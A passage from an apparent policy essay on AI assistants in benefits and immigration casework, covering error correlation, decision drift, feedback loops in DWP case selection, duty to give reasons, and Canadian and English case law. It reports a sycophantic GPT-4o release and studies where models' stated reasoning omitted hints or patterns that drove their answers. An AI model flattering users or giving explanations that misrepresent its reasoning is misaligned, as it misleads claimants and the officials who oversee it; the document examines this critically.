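The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Officials' errors are always somewhat correlated because officials share manuals, training and managers, and Lipsky described whole offices that coped with pressure in the same way. An assistant would add to this existing correlation.

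Correlated errors also weaken second opinions. Suppose two officials would each wrongly deny 10% of valid claims. If their errors are unrelated, the second official will repeat one in ten of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both wrongly deny the same valid claim is 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, so the second official will repeat more than half of the first one's mistakes. So a reviewer who starts from the same summary as the first official is a weaker check than one who starts from the file.

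### Changes to the assistant

A vendor's update can change an assistant's behaviour overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days after complaints. In a benefits office, a model with that fault would tend to confirm whatever the adjudicator already suspected, and there might be no complaints, because each adjudicator would see only an assistant that agreed. Business customers can usually keep a fixed version of a model, which prevents unexpected changes until the vendor retires that version. The office must then switch to a new one, and Pokharel and colleagues found that different models can favour different homeless households for the same scarce housing.

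An edited prompt can have as large an effect as a new model. In Okumura's experiment, models dropped most of their caution when the prompt asked for practical advice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. That edit was easy to notice, but a harmful edit in casework would more likely seem reasonable, such as an instruction to keep summaries to one page.

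Changing the documents a search tool uses can change its answers. If somebody uploads old training slides or reorganises the manual, the tool may miss an exception it used to find. The person who made the change may have thought of it as housekeeping.

Defaults and screen layout affect the official more than they affect the model. For example, an assistant might show the reasons to deny a claim when it opens but put the reasons to grant it one click away. A 2022 experiment by Kube and colleagues, described by Pokharel and colleagues, suggests that what a screen shows can shift a whole group's choices. It asked 458 online participants which of two homeless households should get the better housing. Some saw only the households' details, while others also saw each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, rated low, medium or high. Seeing the predictions moved undecided participants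 towards helping lower-risk households and strengthened the leanings of those who already had a preference. The participants were not caseworkers, who might have resisted more. Still, nobody had told them to change their priorities, and an office could make the same change to its own screens by adding one column.

### Changes in the staff and the claims

Decisions can drift even if nobody changes the assistant. Suppose it would deny 10 more claims in every 100 than the adjudicators would by themselves. In the first month, the adjudicators defer to it in three of these ten cases. A year later, having grown used to the tool, they defer in six. The assistant's advice is the same, but it now adds six denials per 100 claims instead of three. The case of the Dutch grants officials shows where growing reliance can lead, although their computer could replace their judgement so fully only because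 the agency kept standardising the work around it.

Officials may also lose the skill they need to disagree with an AI assistant. Young and colleagues warn that artificial discretion could distance people from tasks that help them learn. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall, and spotting a growth on a screen is unlike judging a claim. For adjudicators, the greater danger may be that new staff never acquire the skill, because someone who has always started from a drafted list of questions has had little practice in noticing what is missing from it.

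A change in the mix of cases can look like drift. If an office grants 80% of claims after layoffs and 40% of claims after people quit, and seven in ten claims follow layoffs, it will grant 68% overall. If only half of claims follow layoffs, the overall rate falls to 60%, even though the office treats each kind of claim as before.

The mix of claims can also cause real drift when an assistant designed around one kind of claim has to handle another. Magesh and colleagues excluded claims from before 2022 to avoid the peculiarities of claims filed at the height of the pandemic. That made sense for their trial, but an assistant built on such data would be least prepared for the next crisis, when its users would also have the least time to correct it. During the pandemic, the share of US unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52%.

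### When past decisions feed back into the assistant

An office that retrains its assistant on recent cases may be training it partly on the assistant's own work. Suppose Colorado's labour department used its assistant for a year and then retrained it on the questions staff had sent, some of which would be the assistant's unedited drafts. A topic that the first version seldom suggested would appear less often in the new examples, and the next version would probably suggest it even less. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of this in *Nature* in 2024. Language models that they trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lost the rare parts of the original data first. Adjudicators' edits would slow the process in a benefits office, but rare material such as unusual safety complaints would still be at risk.

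Feedback can also arise when software chooses which claims officials check. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age, and in these reviews staff ask people already receiving it for evidence that their claims are correct. The department says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the selection may disadvantage some claimants.

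On 22 October, weeks before the test began to attract attention, the department told MPs that it did not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer can be consistent with the test, despite how it sounds, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But a review can still lead to a change in someone's benefit, and choosing whom to review decides who faces that possibility.

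DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 1.15 million reviews up to March 2025. Of these, 21% found the claim incorrect, including some where the claimant was paid too little. That proportion fell each year as the scheme grew.

| Financial year | Reviews | Claims found incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% |

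The department does not explain the fall. It may have reviewed the riskiest claims first, or claims may have become more accurate. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that the last of these figures was lower than the department had expected, so the department has good reason to want a better way of choosing which claims to review. With one claim in five incorrect, four out of five people under review have done nothing that needs correcting.

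Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that the department told MPs its AI for these reviews would use details from historical cases. This can create a loop, depending on how the developers treat unreviewed claims. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claims, of which 20% are incorrect. Officials review 1,500 claims from the first group and find 300 errors, then review 500 from the second and find 100. If the training data counts every unreviewed claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 3% in the first group and 1% in the second. The model will then rate the first group as three times as risky and send reviewers back to it, where they will again find most of the errors. If the developers train only on reviewed claims, the data will show the true rate of 20% for both groups, provided that officials reviewed a representative sample of each.

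Reviewers can create a second feedback loop. If they know that a model flagged a claim, they may search it harder and find a small discrepancy that they would have missed elsewhere, which then counts as proof that the model was right. The department has avoided this in at least one case. Foxglove, a campaign group that is usually critical of such systems, reports in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that caseworkers using one algorithm did not see its risk score and received a random mix of high- and low-risk cases. The department also compares its model for advance payments of Universal Credit with a control group, and says in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* that the model is about three times better at identifying high-risk requests. Both methods provide results for people whom the model would not have picked, and the new selection model will need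 such results too.

The department's own fairness analyses give some reason to worry about who gets picked. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, they found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in the advances model and several pilot tools. These disparities do not prove unfair treatment, because they can reflect real differences in error rates, but a feedback loop would also produce them. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the review scheme, is based on interviews with 22 claimants. Such interviews can show how a review feels and where its procedure fails, but 22 people are too few to show whether selection favours or burdens a group. For now, the live test is an example of how a feedback loop could start in a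 benefits system, but it is not evidence that one has.

### Drift, policy and hidden policy

Not every shift in an office's decisions is drift. If a state legislature narrows the definition of good cause, more claims like Kowal's will fail, as the legislature intended. An agency may also lawfully change how its officials use their discretion, for example by telling them to expect written evidence of a safety complaint. Claimants may think the new policy harsh, but somebody with authority chose it, and a court or parliament can ask that person to defend it.

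A manager can get the same result without announcing anything, by adding "treat undocumented safety complaints with caution" to the assistant's prompt. This too is a policy rather than drift, because somebody ordered it, but it avoids the scrutiny policies normally get. It is easy to hide when an agency keeps its prompts secret, as the Home Office does with its asylum tool.

Something similar happened in the United States with older software. Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers use a risk assessment program to help decide whether to detain people they arrest. In 2018 Reuters reported that the agency had changed the program so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. Before June 2017, the agency's New York office released about 47% of the people it rated as low-risk, and afterwards it released 3%, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued. The government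 had openly hardened its general detention policy that year, so the program was probably not the only cause. But the public learned about the change to the program from journalists, not from the agency.

A new law, a hidden instruction or a vendor's update could each change the denial rate in the same way. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need a record of each configuration change, with its date, author and reason. That record would not show whether officials had come to rely more on the assistant or had lost skill. If managers learn that decisions have drifted and leave the new pattern in place, they can no longer say that nobody chose it.

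## Writing the reasons for a decision

Kowal will get a letter with the decision on her benefits and the reasons for it, but she will never see the assistant's prompt or a record of who changed it. Anyone who reviews the decision will start from that letter. An assistant can draft the letter in seconds to support whichever result the adjudicator prefers.

### What reasons are for

Having to write reasons makes an official think. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) point out that a judge may begin with a snap judgement and a fuzzy understanding of a statute, return to the statute to write the opinion, and reach a different result. Judges sometimes complain that an opinion "won't write". Similarly, an adjudicator who means to refuse Kowal's claim may realise, while writing the sentence about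 complaints, that the text message is a problem.

Reasons also show the claimant why she lost. If the letter says that Kowal never complained, she can produce the message, but she has to guess what to dispute if it says only that she "did not show good cause". A court needs the same information to check that the official applied the right law to the right facts. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, writes that the main purposes of the duty to give reasons in EU law are to inform the person and enable review, and that the duty also encourages careful assessment.

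Less obviously, the reasons for a decision also affect other people's cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article that giving a reason commits a person to something broader than the decision itself. If an adjudicator tells Kowal that a text to a supervisor counts as a complaint, the next claimant who sent one can ask for the same treatment, and the office must agree or explain why their case is different.

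Some decisions need little explanation. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, thinks a description of a car passing a red light is enough to justify a ticket. Pesch says EU courts also require less explanation when a decision follows settled practice. A decision about the disputed meaning of a text message needs more explanation.

### The rules in three countries

The leading American case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, and said that earlier court rulings on fairness required it to refuse. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and declined to look for a better ground, because a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on. The Commission then reached the same result by drawing on its own experience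 of reorganisations, which was the kind of judgement Congress had given it the power to make, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

The *Chenery* rule binds federal agencies, and many state courts apply a similar one. Agencies must clearly disclose the grounds for their decisions. Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that agencies may not give a "contrived" reason for a decision already made. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was a pretext.

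In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a reasonable decision rests on an "internally coherent and rational chain of analysis" and that the reasons must justify the result on the facts and the law. The reasons must deal with the central evidence, but they need not be perfect or mention every document. Government lawyers cannot supply missing reasons in court.

English law places no general duty on public officials to give reasons for their decisions. But many statutes require reasons, as do the immigration rules when the Home Office refuses asylum, and courts will imply a duty where fairness demands it. The reasons can be short, but they must be intelligible and deal with the main points in dispute. Officials may be able to clarify them later, though judges are wary of explanations that first appear after a challenge.

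All these rules make it hard to invent a justification after someone objects, but they do much less to stop an official from getting one from a model before signing the decision.

### Two letters from one file

Suppose the rosters in Kowal's file show one aide on duty on many nights, both before and after she sent her text message, and that state staffing rules allow this. An assistant could draft this letter:

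> You left because you had to lift residents alone at night. The rosters show that you were often the only aide on duty. You told your supervisor that you could not go on working alone, but the staffing did not change. A reasonably prudent person would have left. You had good cause, so we have granted your claim.

It could as easily draft this one:

> You gave several reasons for leaving, including the weekend rota and your commute. The rosters show that night staffing met the required level. You sent one message about working alone, but you did not complain formally or ask to change shifts. A reasonably prudent person would have tried to resolve the problem first. You did not have good cause, so we have refused your claim.

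Both letters apply the right test, and every fact in them is accurate. The first omits the quarrel about weekends and the fact that staffing was lawful, while the second omits the two lifts and the employer's failure to respond. The hard question is whether one text message was a real attempt to fix the problem. The wording of each letter implies an answer, but neither letter gives an argument for it. A reader of either letter would have no reason to suspect that the adjudicator had not thought about the question.

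A capable lawyer could also have written both. But an adjudicator who had not read the file would have struggled to write either, so specific reasons used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had considered the case. Bayes' rule shows how an assistant weakens that evidence. Let C mean that the official considered the file, and A that the reasons look adequate:

P(C | A) = P(A | C) P(C) / [P(A | C) P(C) + P(A | not C) P(not C)]

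An adequate letter of reasons becomes weaker evidence that an official properly considered the case whenever an assistant improves careless officials' letters much more than careful officials' letters. In an invented example, officials properly consider 70 of every 100 files. Working alone, they write adequate reasons for 90% of those files and 20% of the other 30. That gives 63 adequate letters from considered files and 6 from the rest, so a reader of an adequate letter can be 91% sure that an official properly considered the case. If an assistant makes 95% of letters adequate in both groups, the figure drops to 70%, the same as before the reader opened the letter.

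### Whether a model's explanation reflects its answer

If the assistant also recommended the outcome, its draft may not explain what actually led to the recommendation. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, the researchers described two people and switched which of them the evidence pointed to. Models sometimes chose the person who fitted a stereotype both times, citing the evidence when it supported that choice and discounting it when it did not.

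Researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem in 2025 with models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to questions. When the models changed their answers to match the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In separate work that year, Anthropic traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

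Pesch goes too far in writing that the reasons given in a machine-drafted decision always differ from the reasons the model produced it. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind found that a model's written steps are much more informative about its reasoning when the problem is too hard to solve without them. But a letter to Kowal is separate from those steps, and the model may settle on a result with little written reasoning and then compose a letter that fits. The experiments also used puzzles and exam questions, and models older than the best ones of late 2026, so they don't show how often a current assistant's draft would mislead.

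An agency could test its own assistant as Pesch suggests, by submitting the same building application under a German name and an Arabic one and comparing the decisions. If the assistant's recommendation changed but both decision letters cited only the distance to the neighbour's wall, the agency would know that the name had affected the recommendation and that the letters had left this out.

People give unfaithful explanations too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right but attributed their choice to the quality of the knit. An official's stated reasons may be no more accurate about what led to a decision. However, an official can be cross-examined about the decision and is held to those reasons in the next case.

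### Chinook and the Canadian courts

Canadian judges have dealt with these problems in a long series of cases about Chinook, a tool that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) built in 2018. It displays information from visa applications in a spreadsheet, and one module offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) states that Chinook does not use AI, though applicants have often argued that it does. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, Chinook probably should not be called AI. Nothing in the evidence suggests that it writes new text as a language model does. The rulings still matter because lawyers will cite them when officials use software that does write new text.

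In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant argued that AI had produced the refusal of a work permit, but the evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision. The court held that it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* overstates the ruling, since the court did not find that software had written the decision. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read the case more narrowly, as requiring an applicant to connect the Chinook tool to a specific legal error and not just object to it in general.

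The fullest analysis is in *Mehrara*, where the Federal Court (2024) reviewed the refusal of a study permit to Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering. She had run a production workshop until the pandemic halted it, and wanted a Canadian management degree so that she could start again. The officer doubted that she would go home and saw no "logical progression" in her plans. Her study plan had explained the progression in detail, but the officer did not say why that explanation was inadequate. The officer also found that taking her child with her weakened her ties to Iran, without explaining why leaving her husband there did not strengthen them. The court set the refusal aside for these reasons and rejected every argument about Chinook.

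| Argument about Chinook in *Mehrara* | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| It fettered the officer's discretion, meaning that she did not make her own decision. | This was speculation. The applicants' estimate of how little time she spent rested on untested assumptions. |
| Courts should stop presuming that officers who use it have read all the evidence. | The presumption stays, but an applicant can rebut it fairly easily if the reasons ignore important evidence. |
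| The officer's working notes should have been in the court record. | The notes were temporary reminders, not reasons. An official's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all". |
| Its risk warnings could introduce bias. | That is a legitimate concern in general, but the system had flagged no risk in this file. |
| The missing records made the process unfair. | The court could decide this case from the evidence and the reasons alone. |

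The judge added that the department's daily deletion of material from such tools "may not reflect best practice", because other cases might depend on that material. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* describes an earlier case, *Ocran* (2022), in which the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets and the court did not decide whether that made the record deficient.

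In *Mehrara*, the court accepted that Chinook, at least in its current form, did not rework or characterise the evidence. That may not hold for other software. A language model that summarises a study plan or drafts a refusal does rework or characterise the evidence, so a court could accept everything in *Mehrara* and still order an agency to produce a model's summary. An earlier case, *Khosravi* (2023), supports this view. According to Karas and Asadi, the judge said that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

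Proving that this happened is difficult. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the Federal Court required "clear evidence" before the use of Chinook could raise an issue of fairness or reasonableness. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that applicants may need to hire technical experts. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) notes that applicants must show how the tool affected their case, but the information they need is often unavailable, and an expert will not help if the department has deleted it.

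### Why thin reasons lose and fluent ones may not

Applicants have had much more success challenging the reasons for a decision. In *Ilyas*, the Federal Court (2025) reviewed the refusal of a visitor's visa to a Pakistani educator who wanted to explore starting a business. The officer wrote that Ilyas's purpose was "insufficiently substantiated" without explaining why. Ilyas also argued that software alone had made the decision, because three entries in the file had the same time, 4:47:48 pm. The judge found no evidence of that and pointed out that the file identified an officer by number. The judge still set aside the refusal because the reasoning was impossible to follow.

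The government's lawyer suggested in court that the officer might have wanted itineraries or similar documents. The judge agreed that this could have been a valid reason if the officer had given it. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports that in *Bista* (2026), too, the court would not let the minister's lawyer supply reasons that an officer had not given.

Stock phrases do not by themselves make a refusal unlawful. Judges accept that visa officers have a great many applications to decide and that applicants can usually reapply. But the phrases show how little of a refusal may concern the applicant. Mehrara's refusal contains the fragment "Weighing the factors in this application." The same fragment, with the same misplaced full stop, appears in the refusal of a study permit to Zahra Akbar Pour Shandiz, a restaurant manager whose family business had offered to promote her if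 she took an MBA. The officer objected that her employer's letter did not explain why she needed a foreign degree, but never mentioned her six-page study plan, which seemed to explain it. The Federal Court (2026) set aside that refusal too.

A language model would have prevented most of these defeats. It would have mentioned the missing itineraries in Ilyas's refusal, and in Mehrara's it would have summarised her study plan and found something lacking in it. The officer might not have thought any harder, but the reasons would have been much more likely to survive review. In the invented example above, a court could have set aside 24 of the 30 unconsidered decisions because their reasons were inadequate. With the assistant, that number would fall to one or two. Checking for thin reasons will therefore catch less neglect as drafting software improves.

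Courts can still catch specific reasons that are false. In 2026 IRCC refused an application from Kémy Adé, who had a doctorate in the immunology of ageing and worked at a Canadian university. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the refusal letter described her job as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, and disclosed the use of generative AI. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note, says the department does not allow generative AI to support decisions on applications. The letter is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless the policy changed or somebody broke it. Adé could see the mistake at once because it was absurd. She might have found it harder to prove that the officer had ignored her if the letter had described her real work and then dismissed it in general terms.

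A false citation is also easy to expose. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Federal Court found that a "phantom" citation undermined a decision to remove the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. Models are known for inventing citations, but people also get citations wrong, so the false citation alone does not prove that AI wrote the decision.

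### Whether officials can adopt a machine's reasons

The Chinook refusals are the best argument for machine drafts, because the human alternative was often a stock paragraph. Using one takes no thought, applicants learn almost nothing from it, and it sets no standard that a later applicant could invoke. Kowal could at least learn from a model's draft which facts counted against her. That would help claimants who can respond, provided the facts are right. But some who should appeal might give up, because a detailed refusal looks more final than a vague one.

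Pesch argues that a machine's draft can satisfy the duty to give reasons if an official really checks it. The official then adopts the reasoning, even without changing a word, and neither the claimant nor the court needs to know how the model produced it. If no official is meaningfully involved, the draft cannot satisfy the duty, because it does not disclose what led to the decision. This fits existing practice, in which courts judge the reasons an official puts forward and nobody objects when a minister signs a letter that a civil servant wrote.

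The weak point is that officials may not check drafts well enough. Pesch says that a model's output is fully verifiable and that human decision-makers would likely find and correct all errors, but in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions even on easy questions. Checking the statements in the refusal drafted for Kowal would also miss its fault, which is that it leaves out the lifts. Pesch accepts that officials may be tempted to sign without proper scrutiny, and that it will be hard to tell afterwards whether they did. One proposed remedy is to plant occasional errors in drafts and warn officials that they are there. This might keep officials alert, but if they missed a planted error, the agency would have to catch it before it reached a claimant.

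Pasquale takes the opposite view, that thinking about a case is a duty an official cannot delegate. The main authority is *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case about a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A statute required the minister to consider representations about an area sacred to Aboriginal women, and the minister relied on a summary. The court held that the summary was not enough. The minister could have help in finding out what was in the representations, but had to know their contents and judge their worth personally. One judge wrote that a minister who has only a summary of the representations considers "someone else's view of them". On that reasoning, a letter drafted from a machine's summary would be defective even if it was well written.

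The case concerned a particular statute and a named minister, so it does not automatically apply to every benefits adjudicator. Ascher and Lewis quote a milder warning about rulemaking from an American federal appeals court, which said that depending on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an agency's duty to consider public comments. Pasquale also concedes that a minister need not read all of a submission that runs to hundreds of pages, as long as they consider its core arguments.

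Pasquale also claims that reasons should come from someone who can understand what a refusal does to a person. Quebec's courts take a similar view of judging. Saint-Arnaud (2026) reports in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* that the courts' new guidelines restrict judges' use of generative AI and treat judging as a fundamentally human responsibility.

For some purposes, though, it matters little who writes the reasons. Kowal can dispute an accurate and specific letter whoever or whatever wrote it. The objection to an assistant writing the reasons is stronger when they are supposed to make the official think or bind the office later. If the assistant tells Kowal that a single text message doesn't count as a complaint, then tells the next claimant that it does, both letters may be well argued, and adjudicators may not notice the contradiction.

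Pasquale and Malgieri would make one exception, letting software quickly grant the most urgent and obvious claims without written reasons. They would never let it refuse a plausible claim. In a study of about a million applications for US disability benefits, 36% were approved at first and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for money they were due. The exception works best where nobody loses from a grant. In unemployment insurance, a grant can raise the former employer's taxes, so Kowal's employer would want reasons too.

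Nevada's plans show how much can depend on an official's incentives. Pasquale describes a project to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment appeals, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing would therefore be much easier. Mistakes would also be hard to undo, because a court reviewing the ruling cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

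To find out whether a referee had thought about a case, a reviewer would need evidence from outside the letter, such as the first draft, the edits, and which documents the referee opened. The time spent on a case can also be evidence. In *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian court concluded that a minister who had at most 43 minutes for two large files could not have considered them properly. The legal scholar Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, doubts that "thoughtfulness audits" would work well, since rubber-stamping is hard to define and to verify, and even random audits cost money. A long time spent on a file may also reflect distraction rather than thought. But where a model can write adequate reasons for either result, these records may be the only evidence that an official considered the case. They are much like the working notes that the court in *Mehrara* thought barely relevant and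 that IRCC deleted every day.

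## What the law requires of an official who relies on an assistant

The court in *Mehrara* was little concerned with what the officer privately thought, and English courts take much the same approach. In judicial review, a judge asks whether the official had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure, considered the right things and reached a result that a reasonable official could reach, even if it was not the best one. Judges developed these tests for people, and now have to apply them to a caseworker who read an assistant's summary or accepted its recommendation.

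The most detailed application of the law to tools in use is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum summary and policy search tools. The campaign group commissioned it from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, partly to give other groups arguments they could use against the government. The barristers relied on public information and wrote before the summary tool went live. Their opinion is not binding, and no court appears to have ruled on either tool.

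### Whose decision it is

If legislation gives a decision to a particular person, that person must not hand it to somebody else. Ministers are an exception, because a rule from the *Carltona* case of 1943 lets their officials act in their name. A caseworker can therefore decide an asylum claim for the home secretary. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, the UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) warns against assuming that the rule extends to software. Parliament has sometimes settled the point itself, as in the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Sales thinks the delegation problem may not be significant where a human official actively decides with the help of AI.

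The law already distinguishes between taking advice and taking orders. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel under a policy of refusing unless the agriculture minister withdrew an objection. The court held that the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. By the same reasoning, an office could not lawfully tell its caseworkers to refuse every claim that the assistant recommends refusing. The case is harder when the office gives no such instruction but a caseworker accepts every recommendation anyway. Sales suggests that the use of AI could be lawful if officials can show that their oversight was more than token, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data.

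Fettering means giving up discretion by applying a rule, policy or recommendation without considering the individual case. Officials can have a policy without fettering their discretion. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry refused to pay grants on items costing less than £25, and a company that had bought thousands of gas cylinders at about £20 each objected. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An agency may therefore configure an assistant to apply a lawful policy, but its officials must stay willing to make exceptions. An adjudicator who read "claimants must complain first" on the screen and refused to hear why Kowal had not complained formally would be fettering their discretion.

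Sales worries that automated systems apply rigid criteria to every case. This worry fits older rule-based software better than a language model, which may treat two similar claims differently. With a language model, the risk of fettering discretion comes mainly from officials who stop considering whether its answer fits the case.

The barristers did not argue that the Home Office had broken either rule. In a footnote, they said that caseworkers seemed to be using the tools as an aid and keeping their own judgement, though this could change with practice. The government's position is similar. In March 2026, Norris told Parliament that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". The barristers agreed that the tools cannot lawfully do this, but seriously doubted that they do not do it in practice. In the same answer, Norris disclosed that the department was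 working on an assistant to write asylum letters, which would leave caseworkers with less to do themselves. *Decision making machines?* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026), a presentation for public lawyers, still lists delegation and fettering as open questions for automated decisions in general.

The opposite problem arises when an agency disowns what its computer wrote, as in the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018). A taxpayer received a letter from the tax office saying he could settle his debt, apparently including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid. The tax office then said he still owed interest, because an official had only entered details into a template and nobody had decided to waive the interest. Two of the three judges agreed, holding that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The third judge objected that agencies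 increasingly make decisions without a human mental process, and that the law should recognise such decisions.

The majority's view shows that requiring human thought can hurt the people the requirement is supposed to protect. If an assistant wrote a letter granting Kowal's claim and nobody considered the claim before the letter went out, the agency might later say that it had never granted the claim. The ruling does not bind English or American courts, and it would not cover a letter that an adjudicator had read and approved.

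### What the official must consider and find out

The barristers' main argument about individual decisions rests on the duty to consider everything relevant. A caseworker must consider the claimant's interview and the evidence about the claimant's country, but the tools may leave out part of either. A caseworker who relies on the tools' output instead of reading the originals may never consider the missing part, and the decision may be unlawful. The barristers say it is no defence that the software processed the whole transcript, because the duty belongs to the caseworker.

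They also accept that no issue would arise if the caseworker properly considered all the original material. The government says caseworkers must do this, but the barristers, like Illingworth, doubt that they always do. The dispute is largely about facts, and a judge would want evidence of what happened in the particular case.

English courts have dealt with incomplete summaries written by people. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal held that a minister may rely on a briefing but does not count as knowing what officials left out of it. The court upheld the ban because the law did not oblige the minister to consider the missing information. In asylum cases, by contrast, the courts require decision-makers to show that they have properly considered every factor that might help the claimant, so a summary that omits one is more likely to make the decision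 unlawful.

A decision can also be unlawful because of a mistake of fact. Under *E* (2004), the fact must be objectively verifiable, the claimant must not be responsible for the mistake, and the mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning. An assistant's summary could easily lead to such a mistake if it invented an arrest or gave the wrong date, but not if it was accurate and only put the main danger last, because emphasis is not a verifiable fact.

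The barristers find a significant risk of such mistakes, partly because 9% of summaries failed in the pilot. The Home Office's later live checks are better evidence for this, since no caseworker used the faulty pilot summaries.

Officials must also make reasonable enquiries, a rule known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case about schools. The adjudicator must find out enough about Kowal's claim, and cannot excuse a gap by saying that the assistant never suggested the question. The agency must also find out enough about the assistant. The barristers say that the Home Office should measure how often each tool is wrong, how it affects the quality of decisions and whether it is biased. They say it should also assess alternatives, such as clearer policy notes, and keep monitoring after the rollout.

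The Home Office can reasonably defend its enquiries before the rollout, because it ran pilots and published an evaluation. Courts usually intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its enquiries sufficient, although they scrutinise asylum decisions more closely. The Home Office's position since the rollout is weaker. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the minister Anna Turley confirmed in August 2026 that testing of the policy search tool had stopped. Four months earlier, Norris had said it was continuing.

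The barristers often cite the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, official guidance that departments should test AI tools, keep meaningful human control and be open with the public. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the playbook's principles. That alone probably does not make the tools unlawful. The barristers doubt that departments have a direct legal duty to follow the playbook as a whole, but expect judges to use it in deciding what is reasonable and fair.

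### Fair procedure and equal treatment

The opinion's boldest claim is that fairness entitles asylum claimants to know that AI is being used and how, and to see what it produces. Norris said in April 2026 that the Home Office gave claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that this had not changed with AI. The department had said earlier, in response to a freedom-of-information request, that the summary was an additional aid and that the decision-maker still had to review the full transcript.

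Disclosure makes practical sense because the claimant is the person most likely to notice that a summary has left something out. The barristers also cite *Eisai* (2008), in which the Court of Appeal found that the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service had acted unfairly. The body had given a drug company only a read-only copy of a spreadsheet model it relied on, so the company could not test the model properly.

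But claimants have no general right to see a caseworker's private notes, and they can normally get the transcript itself. So a court might decide that fairness requires access to the evidence but not to an aid for reading it. That decision would be less convincing if caseworkers turned out to be relying on the aid.

Data protection law is a more ordinary way to get the same document. A summary of a claimant's interview is personal data, so it must be accurate, and the claimant can usually ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. The law makes an exception where this would harm immigration control, but the barristers could not foresee it applying here. The main obstacle is that claimants who don't know the summary exists will rarely ask for it.

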